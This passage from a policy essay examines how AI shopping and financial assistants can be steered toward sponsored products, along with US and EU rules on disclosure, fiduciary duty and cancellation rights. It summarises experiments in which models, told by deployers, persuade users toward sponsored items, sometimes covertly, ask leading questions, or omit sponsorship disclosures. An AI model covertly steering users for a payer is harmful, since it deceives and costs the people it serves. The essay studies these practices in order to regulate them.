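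In the paper's example, two pairs of headphones have the same battery life, but one is more comfortable and the other is better on a third feature. The model asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about the third feature truthfully answers "comfort" and gets the wrong pair. An assistant could do the same to the saver by asking whether they prefer an experienced manager or a famous name, and never asking about charges.

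All this evidence comes from models told about a sponsor, and Li's harmful result required an explicit instruction to mislead. The experiments therefore show what a deployer could do and how readily some models would comply, but not how often companies do it.

### Where an AI incentive can sit

A human adviser's incentive is usually visible in a pay agreement, but an AI agent's could be in any of several places. A ban only on payments for each recommendation would miss most of them.

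| Place | How it could favour fund A | What a ban would have to forbid |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions, the deployer's standing text that the model reads before the user's message | "Mention fund A where relevant" | Instructions that favour a product because it pays |
| Training rewards | The developer rewards replies that lead to profitable sales | Training the model on what each sale earns |
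| Internal settings | An engineer adjusts the running model to make it keener on buying | Adjustments made for the seller's benefit |
| Questions to the customer | The agent never asks about charges | Choosing questions according to who pays |
| The set of products | Fund B never reaches the model | Payment for including or excluding a product |
| Ranking | Fund A heads the list that the model reads | Paid positions in anything the model uses to recommend |

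Deployers can change a model's instructions in minutes, but training is harder to correct. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, points out that a financial adviser's commission is distinct from the advice, whereas a commercial goal used in training becomes hard to separate from how the model answers everything. If a developer rewarded a model for selling fund A and the payments later stopped, the model could keep favoring fund A until somebody retrained it, much as the Canadian advisers kept their expensive funds.

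A bias can also exist without any written instruction. In *Your AI, On a Dial*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) changed the activity of a single neuron in each of five open-weight models, without changing the prompt or the model's stored parameters. Turning this "dial" made a model steadily more inclined to buy or to sell shares on the same evidence, and changed what information it searched for. The effect held steady in long texts, while the effect of a written instruction faded. The dial shifts a model's general stance and does not promote a particular fund, but a broker that earns money on every purchase would benefit from a model that is more inclined to buy.

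A model may also favour its maker without any outside payment. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems downplay controversies about the companies that created them. Companies that sell their services through their own assistants have reason to check for this and for biased product recommendations, which are a separate behaviour.

A commission ban for AI agents would therefore work better as a limit on the information the system can use. Nothing that shapes a recommendation, from training to the final reply, could use data on what each product earns for the deployer, the developer or their affiliates. The rule would have to cover the whole system because, in Li's experiment, the program that chose the product already had no sponsorship data, and the bias was introduced by the question.

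### The SEC's attempt at a rule for software

On 26 July 2023 the US SEC (2023) proposed requiring brokers and advisers to check whether their use of predictive technology put the firm's interest ahead of investors'. If it did, the firm would have to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. Dechert's *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI by Broker-Dealers* described this as a shift away from the traditional reliance on disclosure.

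The SEC argued that predictive data analytics could spread a conflict of interest to many investors very quickly. Its chair, Gary Gensler, made his case in the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*. He stressed how well these systems predict individual behaviour. He thought an app that optimised partly for its owner's benefit had a conflict of interest, and that the duty to put investors first should apply whatever technology a firm used. He also acknowledged that AI could bring large benefits to finance.

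Hester Peirce, a commissioner who voted against the proposal, thought it showed hostility to technology and a loss of faith in investors' ability to think for themselves when given the facts. Peirce (2023) also objected that the rules were too prescriptive and that the SEC had ignored whether firms could carry them out. InvestmentNews' *SEC proposal would require brokers, advisors to remediate conflicts* reports that she also worried advisers would avoid advanced tools altogether.

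Much of the criticism concerned the proposal's scope. *SEC’s New Rules on Use of Data Analytics by Broker-Dealers*, a piece by lawyers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, noted that "covered technology" went far beyond what most people would call predictive analytics. The proposal also covered any use of that technology to communicate with investors, even if the firm recommended nothing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) called the proposal "entirely unworkable" and complained that the SEC had overlooked the existing rules on recommendations.

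The SEC (2025) withdrew the proposal on 17 June 2025, along with 13 others from 2020 to 2023. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules Impacting Investment Advisers* links the decision to testimony two weeks earlier, in which the new chair, Paul Atkins, promised to return rulemaking to "regular order". 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* reports that the Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group, welcomed the withdrawal and said the analytics rule would have imposed broad and prescriptive burdens.

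The critics were right that the proposal was too broad, because a rule that covers ordinary calculation tools gives firms a great deal of paperwork for little protection. But their objection would be much weaker against a rule limited to AI agents that recommend products to retail customers. The proposal also covered only brokers and investment advisers, so an unregistered chatbot company could have ignored it.

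### Whether existing rules are enough

The case for relying on existing law is strongest for authorised firms, which owe their customers the same duties whether or not they use a chatbot. A second set of rules for AI would cost money, might conflict with the first, and could push firms back to human advisers, whose record in Boston was not good. Regulators also know more about how the existing duties work than about how new ones would.

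For ordinary goods, supporters of this view can point to the FTC's powers over unfair or deceptive practices and to its endorsement guidelines, which call for sellers to disclose connections that affect a recommendation's credibility. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) accept that these powers might cover a self-serving agent. But they note that the FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer", and that nobody knows which kinds of steering the agency would call unfair. An operator outside the regulatory perimeter currently faces little legal risk if its assistant favours fund A but tells the saver the truth about it.

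### Proposals for loyal AI

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers, starting with fields such as finance and healthcare. They argue that users cannot protect themselves from a conflict when they never see the options an agent rejected. Under their proposal, companies would have to:

- reveal commercial relationships that could influence the agent;
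- prevent it from steering users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm them;
- use data from the agent's work only for the user's task, unless the user agrees to more;
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

Under the proposal, a company would owe the duty only when its agent acts with authority that the user has delegated, and only within that task. The duty would clearly cover an agent that buys fund A for the saver, but it might not cover an assistant that only recommends the fund, even though the saver could lose just as much by following the advice. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, from June 2026, would bar agents from benefiting their provider at the user's expense, but it is still a discussion draft.

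Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026) that courts can impose fiduciary duties on AI deployers without waiting for Congress. Judges have long decided from the facts whether one party invited another's trust. For AI, they could consider how a company marketed and designed the system, how the system presented itself, and how people relied on it. A deployer that invited such trust could not take kickbacks or disclaim its duty in the terms of service. This test would cover the saver's assistant if it behaved like an adviser, even if it never bought anything.

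Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts will go this far, because the law of agency requires the user to have direct control over the agent's actions. This conflicts less with Marks's position than it seems to, because Marks bases fiduciary status on trust, which is a looser test than agency. But courts would reach different answers under that test for years, which is a good reason to prefer a statute.

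In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that companies should accept an adviser's duties because they build chatbots to seem attentive and competent, and people respond by treating them as advisers. Erickson would require a "digital fiduciary" to disclose a conflict, remove it, or refuse to give advice. Erickson replies to the objection that this is impractical by saying that doctors and law firms could have said the same. This reply is a better answer to the claim that loyalty is too expensive than to the claim that nobody can guarantee a model's behaviour.

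Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, respond to the second claim by arguing that if a company cannot ensure its agent's good faith, that is a reason not to deploy it. They also cite Walmart's statement that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who did not. That figure doesn't show that Sparky steered shoppers into spending more, since people planning a large shop may be more likely to use it.

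Lange offers the most useful order of remedies. A company must eliminate a conflict if it can. Otherwise, it must keep the conflict from affecting its decisions about the product, and if that is also impossible, it must stop the conflicted activity. The operator can easily eliminate a payment from fund A by refusing it. An interest in keeping users engaged is harder to remove, so Lange suggests separating the teams that pursue engagement from those that shape the model's behaviour, with independent reviews and records of important decisions. As in *Capital Gains*, the company could breach its duty even if nobody proved a loss.

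Lange also acknowledges the serious objections that Khan and Pozen raised in 2019 to earlier plans for treating digital companies as fiduciaries. They argued that a company cannot easily be loyal to users while its business depends on exploiting their attention, that authorities would struggle to enforce the duty across a huge platform, and that the reassuring label might displace stronger measures. A duty limited to recommendations and purchases avoids some of these problems, but it is still difficult to enforce because an overcharged customer may never notice and has little reason to sue over a small loss. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore doubt that private lawsuits would be enough.

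The company making the payment could also be liable under fiduciary law. Daniel Solove, a law professor writing on TeachPrivacy, notes that courts can hold outsiders liable for inducing a fiduciary to betray a client's trust. If that principle applied to AI, fund A's manager could owe the saver compensation for paying for the recommendation.

### Keeping advertising out of the answer

Voluntary promises by AI companies are a less intrusive solution. OpenAI promises that advertisers do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads. If a company keeps such a promise, its users get free or cheap access without advice influenced by advertisers, and regulators do not have to decide what loyalty means in every conversation.

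A shopping experiment gives this position good support. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored. When the search engine placed those books near the top, people chose one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally, the figure was 27%, not significantly higher than for search. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose them, it rose to 61%. Most of the influence came from what the chatbot said, and OpenAI promises that advertisers cannot buy influence over what its chatbot says.

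Similar shares of customers in each group kept their book when offered a dollar instead, so the experiment did not show that persuaded customers liked their books less. This is weak evidence about pensions, however, because buyers can judge a dollar book much sooner than a pension.

Keeping ads out of the answers also stops protecting users once they leave the neutral assistant. If fund A's manager ran a sponsored agent, a saver who clicked on its ad would be talking to a patient, well-informed agent with a strong incentive to sell them the fund.

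In the late 1990s, Wall Street banks said that their analysts were independent, while some analysts recommended shares in companies whose business the banks wanted. In 2003 ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle the resulting cases. The settlement also required them to separate research from investment banking and to stop basing analysts' pay on banking revenue. A similar rule for AI companies would prevent advertising revenue from influencing the training, instructions and product data behind an assistant's answers. The FTC can already pursue a company that breaks a public promise to keep advertising out of its assistant's answers, but without such a rule the company can lawfully announce a new policy and start selling places in them.

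## Telling the customer who pays and that the seller is a machine

If an operator sells places in its assistant's answers, the mildest legal requirement is that it disclose this to users. Disclosure costs little and leaves people free to choose. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy includes it.

An AI agent may have to disclose both that someone pays for its recommendation and that it is software. A customer who knows one of these facts may not know the other. Nearly everyone who opens ChatGPT knows it is a machine, but they can't infer from that whether a fund it recommends pays the operator. Someone who answers a call from a solar company knows the company stands to gain, but may not suspect that the voice is synthetic.

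### Disclosing the payment

For ordinary goods in the United States, the main guidance is the FTC's endorsement guides, last revised in 2023. They define an endorsement as an advertising message that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. If the endorser has a connection with the seller that the audience would not expect, and that would change how far they trust the endorsement, the guides call for a clear and conspicuous disclosure. It should be "difficult to miss" and, in interactive media, unavoidable. In 2023 the FTC, with computer-generated influencers in mind, widened the definition of an endorser to include anything that appears to be a person, group or institution. An assistant that earns a fee for praising the $1,200 laptop fits that definition reasonably well, and a line about commissions in its terms of service would not be enough disclosure.

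The guides only explain how the FTC reads the general ban on deception. The agency would still have to prove that hiding the fee misled people.

American brokers and investment advisers have a more specific duty. Since June 2020 they have had to give retail customers a relationship summary, Form CRS, which is two pages long for most firms. It explains in plain language what the firm offers, what it charges, how it makes money and what conflicts of interest result. It also lists questions for customers to ask, including how those conflicts might affect them. A firm that offers only automated advice has no person to answer these questions, so it must publish its answers online.

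A broker must deliver the summary no later than its first recommendation, which in a chat could be the second reply. But the summary describes the firm in general, so a saver could read on Monday that some funds pay the firm and not connect this with the broker's recommendation of fund A on Thursday. Regulation Best Interest partly addresses this by requiring brokers to disclose material conflicts in writing by the time they recommend something. A chatbot company that falls outside financial regulation doesn't have to give the saver either document.

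The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans two kinds of hidden payment outright. A trader may not pay for editorial content that promotes its product without making the payment clear, and a company may not answer a consumer's search query with results that someone has paid to move up the list without saying so. A question to a shopping assistant looks very much like a search query, although the drafters had ranked lists in mind. In *Peek & Cloppenburg* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that payment for editorial content need not be money, so an operator could not escape that ban by taking something else of value from fund A. Britain has similar bans in its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. EU investment firms must also tell clients about any payment from a fund, including its amount, before providing the service.

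### Disclosing the machine

The EU also has the broadest rule on machine identity. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, companies whose AI systems deal directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A grace period until 2 December applied only to a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on generated content, and only for older systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible where one company provides both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

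The duty falls on the "provider", the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A shop that commissions a sales agent and brands it as its own is therefore probably both the provider and the deployer.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) explain what the notice should look like. The Commission approved the text on 20 July but left formal adoption until every translation was ready (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). The duty to give the notice took effect regardless of when the guidelines were adopted.

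One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough. A clause in the terms and conditions, the word "assistant", or a general statement that a website uses AI will not be enough. The European Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in some settings, including financial advice and insurance. The system must also identify itself when a user asks what it is or seems confused about it. Companies need no notice if it is obvious that the system is a machine, but the guidelines limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", which excludes a shop's helpdesk chatbot. A human employee who uses AI to draft replies generally needs no notice, provided the employee properly reviews and sends them.

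The guidelines also require AI agents to disclose whom they act for. A merchant's sales agent would have to say that it is an AI and that it works for the merchant, which is most of what a customer needs to know. These disclosures help the saver much less, because the guidelines leave payments to consumer law. The assistant could truthfully say that it acts for its operator without mentioning fund A's fee.

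American states have narrower rules. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity if the aim is to deceive them about the content of a message and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote. As enacted, it protects any company that discloses the bot. It also requires proof of intent, so a company that never mentions the subject might not break it. Maine's 2025 law is easier to apply. It bars businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to think they are dealing with a human, unless the business gives clear notice. Utah requires a business to answer truthfully when a consumer clearly asks if they are talking to AI. It also requires licensed professionals to disclose the use of AI, even if no one asks, in high-risk interactions such as those involving financial advice.

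Sellers have had good reason not to disclose that a caller is a machine. In a field experiment published in 2019, Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers became curt and assumed that it knew less and cared less, even though it followed the same script. The drop would probably be smaller now that so many people use AI every day, but it shows why a voluntary disclosure rule would fail on sales calls.

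Telling customers that the seller is a machine could also make some of them trust the advice more. Sundar and Kim found in 2019 that people who tended to see machines as safer and more objective than humans were more willing to give a machine agent their credit-card details. A saver who thinks that way might infer from "I am an AI" that nobody is earning a commission.

### What happens when a human adviser discloses a conflict

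The best-known evidence against disclosure comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a closer look sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Advisers who wanted high guesses suggested about $20 on average when the guesser didn't know about their incentive, and about $24 when it was disclosed. The guessers allowed for the bias, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off.

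The researchers gave two explanations. An adviser who expects the customer to discount the advice has a strategic reason to exaggerate more. Disclosure can also ease the adviser's conscience, because the customer has had fair warning. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, and also found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it side by side with unbiased advice.

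Disclosure can also put pressure on the customer. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found in six experiments that people who learned of an adviser's interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Once both sides know that the adviser gains if the customer agrees, refusing means denying the adviser a favour. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. Customers may also worry that refusing looks like an accusation. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found this worry in three medical scenarios and in a field experiment with real money.

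These effects should carry over to software unevenly. A language model earns no commission and probably has no conscience, but the people who write its instructions have both incentives and consciences. A deployer that labels fund A "Sponsored" may then feel legally and morally entitled to tell the model to promote it more aggressively. Customers are probably less embarrassed about refusing a chatbot than a person, especially in a typed chat that they can close. A warm voice agent that remembers their family's names might bring back some of that embarrassment.

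### A disclosure that hid the cheaper loan

Customers can also misread an accurate disclosure. In 2002 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed that mortgage brokers disclose what lenders paid them for arranging loans at above-standard interest rates. *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2004), a study by FTC economists, tested the idea on about 500 recent mortgage customers. Each customer saw the costs of two invented loans. Some forms also showed what the lender paid the broker for one loan, while the other loan came from a direct lender that had nothing to disclose under the proposal.

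| Result | Without the payment disclosure | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the cheaper loan, when the broker's loan cost less | About 90% | 63–72% |
| Chose the cheaper loan | 85–94% | 60–70% |
| Recognised that two loans cost the same | 95–99% | 49–57% |

The ranges cover different versions of the form. When the loans cost the same, most people who answered wrongly thought the direct lender's loan was cheaper. They apparently treated the broker's payment as an extra cost, although the form already included everything they would pay. Lacko and Pappalardo estimated that errors on this scale could cost borrowers hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Their simplified forms made the disclosure harder to overlook than it would be in real paperwork, so they did not offer this estimate as a forecast.

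The direct lender might have been earning just as much from its loan. AI agents raise the same problem. An operator that owns fund A receives no commission, so it would have nothing to report under a rule that covers only payments from outsiders.

### When disclosure helped

The same economists, Lacko and Pappalardo, had better results when they disclosed the cost of the loan. For *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (2007), they interviewed 36 recent borrowers and tested existing and redesigned forms on more than 800. According to the FTC, the redesigned forms significantly helped people recognise what a loan would cost.

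Cost disclosure has also changed what people do with their own money. Bertrand and Morse (2011) worked with a chain of American payday lenders to show some customers who had already come into the shop how the fees would add up in dollars over several months. The effect was modest: these customers borrowed about 11% less over the next four months.

A duty to disclose can also change the adviser's behavior. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who were free to decline a conflict of interest did so more often when they would have to disclose it. An operator might turn down fund A's payment to avoid an embarrassing notice, and the saver would benefit without having to read a disclosure.

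Researchers disagree about how far the experimental results apply outside the laboratory, where advisers have reputations and customers may punish them. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment and concluded that disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, answer that the experiments favourable to disclosure often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A saver rarely gets such clear evidence about a pension, so a biased assistant would probably lose customers to competitors slowly, if at all.

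### The bookshop experiments

The bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues was also the most direct test of sponsorship labels in a chatbot. American e-book readers chose from 5,495 popular titles, a random fifth of which were sponsored. Those in the chat groups talked to a model from OpenAI (GPT-5.2), Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5), Google (Gemini 3 Pro), DeepSeek (v3.2) or Alibaba (Qwen3 235b).

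The researchers also tested two other versions of the persuading chatbot. With one, they warned people in advance that it would promote some books, and labeled each of those books "Sponsored". With the other, they told the model to hide what it was doing.

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, towards which books. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Participants could also swap their book for a dollar. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let everyone decide again. The last column shows how much this changed the share who kept their book.

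| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (could be chance) |
| Chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
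| Chatbot told to persuade secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Labels and a warning together lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, so they may have had a benefit that the study was too small to confirm. Even with a 15-point fall, 46% of people would have chosen a sponsored book, more than twice the 20% expected from random choice. The researchers ran the unlabelled group in January 2026 and the labelled group in February, which slightly weakens the comparison.

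Most people did not notice the persuasion. Only 22% of the unlabelled group reported any bias, though those who did usually named the right books. The labelled group's 35% probably understates what people knew, because the question was about "bias", and someone who saw an honest label might reasonably have answered no.

Few participants changed their decision after learning the truth. In the labelled group, 38.7% had kept their book before the explanation. That share then fell by 5 points, so about one in eight of those who had kept the book switched to the dollar. Even a fall of that size is odd, because these participants had already seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the word "Sponsored" but didn't use it to judge the chatbot's arguments.

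The models' tactics help explain why the labels had only a small effect. The models wrote over 60 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and often tied it to the reader's stated tastes. But the two tactics most closely associated with readers choosing the sponsored book were adding caveats to the rival books and describing them flatly. A label on the sponsored book doesn't warn readers about the faint praise given to the other four. These are only correlations, because the models chose their own tactics.

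With the labels, the models also used nearly the same sales tactics as in the unlabelled group, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Readers can draw that conclusion even when no model suggests it. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that a blogger's disclosure could make readers trust the blogger's expertise more, though less so when they stopped to think about it.

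Another possible explanation is that the label gave participants no reason to avoid a book. The sponsored books were chosen at random from a list of popular titles and were free to the participant, so sponsorship was not a sign of a worse book, and participants lost nothing by ignoring the label. In the $40,000 case, the payment comes out of a charge the saver pays, so the label is a real warning. Savers might take more notice of a label when $6,500 is at stake than when the product is a free book, but they would also find it harder to check the assistant's arguments.

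The experiment has other limits. It covered a single session, and people might grow more suspicious or more trusting over months of use. The researchers told the models to persuade strongly, which a cautious company might not do. But a real advertiser would match books to the reader instead of choosing them at random, which could make the persuasion stronger.

### Who would ask for a table?

A customer can also do something about a hidden sponsor without any disclosure. In their flight-booking test, Maier and colleagues tried adding four requests to the customer's message, including the request for a neutral table. Each figure is the share of replies that recommended the expensive sponsored flight.

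| What the customer added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The OpenAI models were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Requesting a table worked best, but requesting the cheapest acceptable flight without a table worked nearly as well, and the researchers never tested the table request on its own.

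Asking the assistant to be independent was the least effective request, though it is probably the first one an ordinary customer would think of. It had no effect on one of Google's small Gemma models. Only a customer who already suspected a sponsor or cared most about price would think of the more effective requests. Maier and colleagues want schools to teach such habits, and expect price-comparison services to limit what sponsors can charge. They accept that neither would help someone in financial trouble whom an assistant sends to a payday lender, because that person cannot shop around.

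The saver is somewhere in between. A 58-year-old with $40,000 has time to compare funds, but may not know that a 1.5% charge is high. The people most likely to ask for a table of fund charges are those who already follow them and so are least likely to need it. Deployers know this in advance, so it makes more sense to require them to show the comparison than to hope that customers ask.

### A notice for the $40,000 case

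A bare "Sponsored" label would tell the saver that a payment exists, but not what it means for the pension. The mortgage experiments suggest leading with costs and showing them for both funds. Suppose again that fund A passes a third of its charge to the operator. The notice could then read:

> **Fund A costs you about $600 in the first year. Fund B costs about $80.** If both earn 5% a year before charges, you would have about $6,500 less at 67 with fund A. Fund A pays us about $200 in the first year if you choose it. Fund B pays us nothing.

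The machine notice belongs at the start of the conversation and can be a single line: "You are talking to an AI system run by this company." The payment notice should appear later, just before the assistant first discusses either fund. A saver who saw it at the start might have forgotten it by then, and one who saw it only after the recommendation would have to reconsider several paragraphs of argument. The order confirmation screen should show the payment figures again.

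The app should print the notice from fixed text, with figures from the funds' own records and without any input from the model. In the tests by Maier and colleagues, GPT-4o clearly disclosed the sponsorship only 29% of the time when it brought up a sponsored flight. A model that writes its own notice could also explain it away, for instance by saying that the operator accepts payments only from funds it trusts. A notice from outside the conversation may also feel less like a request for a favour, if the findings about human advisers apply to AI agents.

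The same notice should appear if the operator owns fund A and profits directly. It should not appear when the operator has no stake in the choice, because people stop reading warnings they see every time. The European Commission makes the same point about AI notices, citing "banner blindness". A voice agent would need a shorter version, such as "Fund A pays us, and it costs you about $520 a year more than fund B."

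The notice works only if fund B is on the screen. If the operator listed only expensive funds, the saver would see no reason to leave, even with accurate figures. The notice therefore needs an outside benchmark, such as the typical charge on a broad index fund.

A deployer could test this cheaply by showing the notice to a random half of its users, asking which fund costs less, and counting how many in each half choose fund A. If most users understood the notice but still chose fund A without one of the good reasons for doing so, disclosure would have failed, and a regulator would have to impose a duty of loyalty or ban the payment instead.

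### Free-speech limits in the United States

An American law that required this notice would compel companies to speak, and the First Amendment limits such laws. The leading case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

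The figures for charges and payments should pass that test, because they are facts about the operator's own business and a saver who doesn't know them is easily misled. The $6,500 figure is slightly more open to challenge because it depends on an assumed return, although the notice states the assumption. A compelled warning that "this advice is biased" would be at real risk of failing, because the operator could fairly dispute it.

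In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina law that required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors, before asking for money, what share of their past collections had reached charities. It did so partly because the disclosure would probably end many conversations before the fundraiser could explain. But the Court added that a state could still require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals, and sales talk has weaker constitutional protection than charitable appeals. By analogy, a state should be able to require a sales agent to disclose that it is software working for a seller.

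A rule requiring every bot to disclose that it is a machine, regardless of topic, would be harder to defend. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to an early draft of California's law because it could have unmasked people who use bots for anonymous political or artistic speech. The final text covers only deception connected with sales and elections.

The outside benchmark may be the part of the notice that is hardest to defend in court. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, tell patients about free or low-cost services from the state, including abortion. The Court said *Zauderer* did not apply, partly because the notice concerned the state's services and not the clinics' own. An operator could argue that *Zauderer* likewise does not cover a duty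 to advertise fund B, which a rival sells. A legislature could reduce the risk by requiring only an average, such as "Broad index funds typically charge about 0.2% a year," which puts fund A's price in context without naming a competitor.

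## Using delay and cancellation rights against AI persuasion

A saver receives the notice about fund A's payment in the middle of a conversation with a persuasive agent. The law can also give customers time away from the seller. It can require the seller to wait a fixed period before completing the sale, or it can let the sale go through at once and give the buyer a cooling-off period in which to cancel.

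A customer who does nothing keeps the product under a right to cancel, but never buys it when there is a pause before the sale.

### Who can cancel

The American Cooling-Off Rule dates from the 1970s, when door-to-door selling was a common source of complaints. It gives buyers until midnight on the third business day after the sale to cancel. The FTC's *16 CFR Part 429* covers sales in which the seller "personally solicits" a buyer away from the seller's own place of business, even if the buyer invited the visit. A consumer leaflet from the FTC (2019) gives minimum prices of $25 for sales at the buyer's home and $130 for sales at temporary locations, and lists exceptions that include sales made entirely online, by mail or by telephone. If an AI agent pressures someone into buying a $1,200 laptop inside an app, the buyer therefore has no right to cancel under this rule.

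Other American laws fill some of the gaps. Federal law gives borrowers three business days to cancel many loans secured by their home, but not the mortgage used to buy it. States have added cancellation rights for purchases such as gym memberships, and most give buyers of life insurance and annuities a "free look" of ten days or more. Buyers of ordinary investment funds have no general equivalent.

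The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive is much broader, letting consumers withdraw within 14 days, without giving a reason, from most contracts made at a distance or away from the trader's premises. Britain has kept the same right in its Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013. The 14 days start on delivery for goods and when the parties make the contract for services. The exceptions include custom-made and perishable goods, hotel bookings for set dates, and downloads that have begun with the buyer's consent. The buyer often pays the return postage, and the trader can reduce the refund for wear beyond what inspecting the goods required.

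In the EU, people who buy financial services at a distance also have 14 days to cancel, or 30 days for personal pensions. But this right excludes products whose price moves with the market, including units in investment funds, because buyers could otherwise cancel only if the price fell. Britain has a similar exception. A saver who bought fund A through an app would therefore usually have no right to cancel in any of the three jurisdictions. If the saver opened a personal pension to hold the fund, they would probably have a right to cancel in the EU and Britain.

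### The EU rules that began in June 2026

The European Union's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023), which has applied since 19 June 2026, requires traders that make contracts through an online interface to provide a withdrawal function. In practice, this is a clearly labelled button that stays available throughout the withdrawal period. The consumer presses it, identifies the contract and confirms, and the trader must acknowledge the request. Arthur Cox, a law firm, explains in its guide *Distance marketing reforms* that the aim is to make withdrawal at least as easy as buying. The duty covers every distance contract with a right of withdrawal, so it applies to goods such as laptops as well as to loans.

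A company whose agent takes orders by chat should put this cancellation button outside the conversation. If customers had to cancel through the agent, it could question their reasons, offer a discount and pitch the product again.

Financial firms must also send a reminder of the withdrawal right if the customer received the required information less than a day before signing. According to Mondaq's *Distance marketing reforms finalised*, the reminder must arrive between one and seven days after the contract. An AI agent can explain a loan and complete the sale within minutes, so nearly all its sales would trigger this duty. If the firm never supplies the information and terms, the withdrawal period runs for 12 months and 14 days. The right never expires if the firm fails to tell the customer about it in a lasting form.

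Where a financial firm uses a chatbot or robo-adviser, customers can also ask for a human before they sign and, in justified cases, afterwards. According to the European Parliament's summary, this is meant to help them understand how the contract would affect their finances. Talking to a human should help customers whom the chatbot has confused, but it does less to address a conflict of interest, because the human works for the same firm and may earn a bonus on the same product. More specific EU laws also take precedence over the directive, so advice on funds may fall under the investment rules instead.

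### Why so few buyers cancel

Jeff Sovern, an American law professor, has collected the most useful evidence on whether people use these rights. His *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014) describes a 2010 survey of businesses subject to three-day cancellation rules, most of them home-improvement contractors. Research assistants called 1,875 businesses. Of the 200 that answered questions, 155 said they gave customers written notice of the right to cancel. Among those 155, 35% said buyers never cancelled within three days, another 29% said fewer than 1% did, and only 3% reported a rate of 10% or more.

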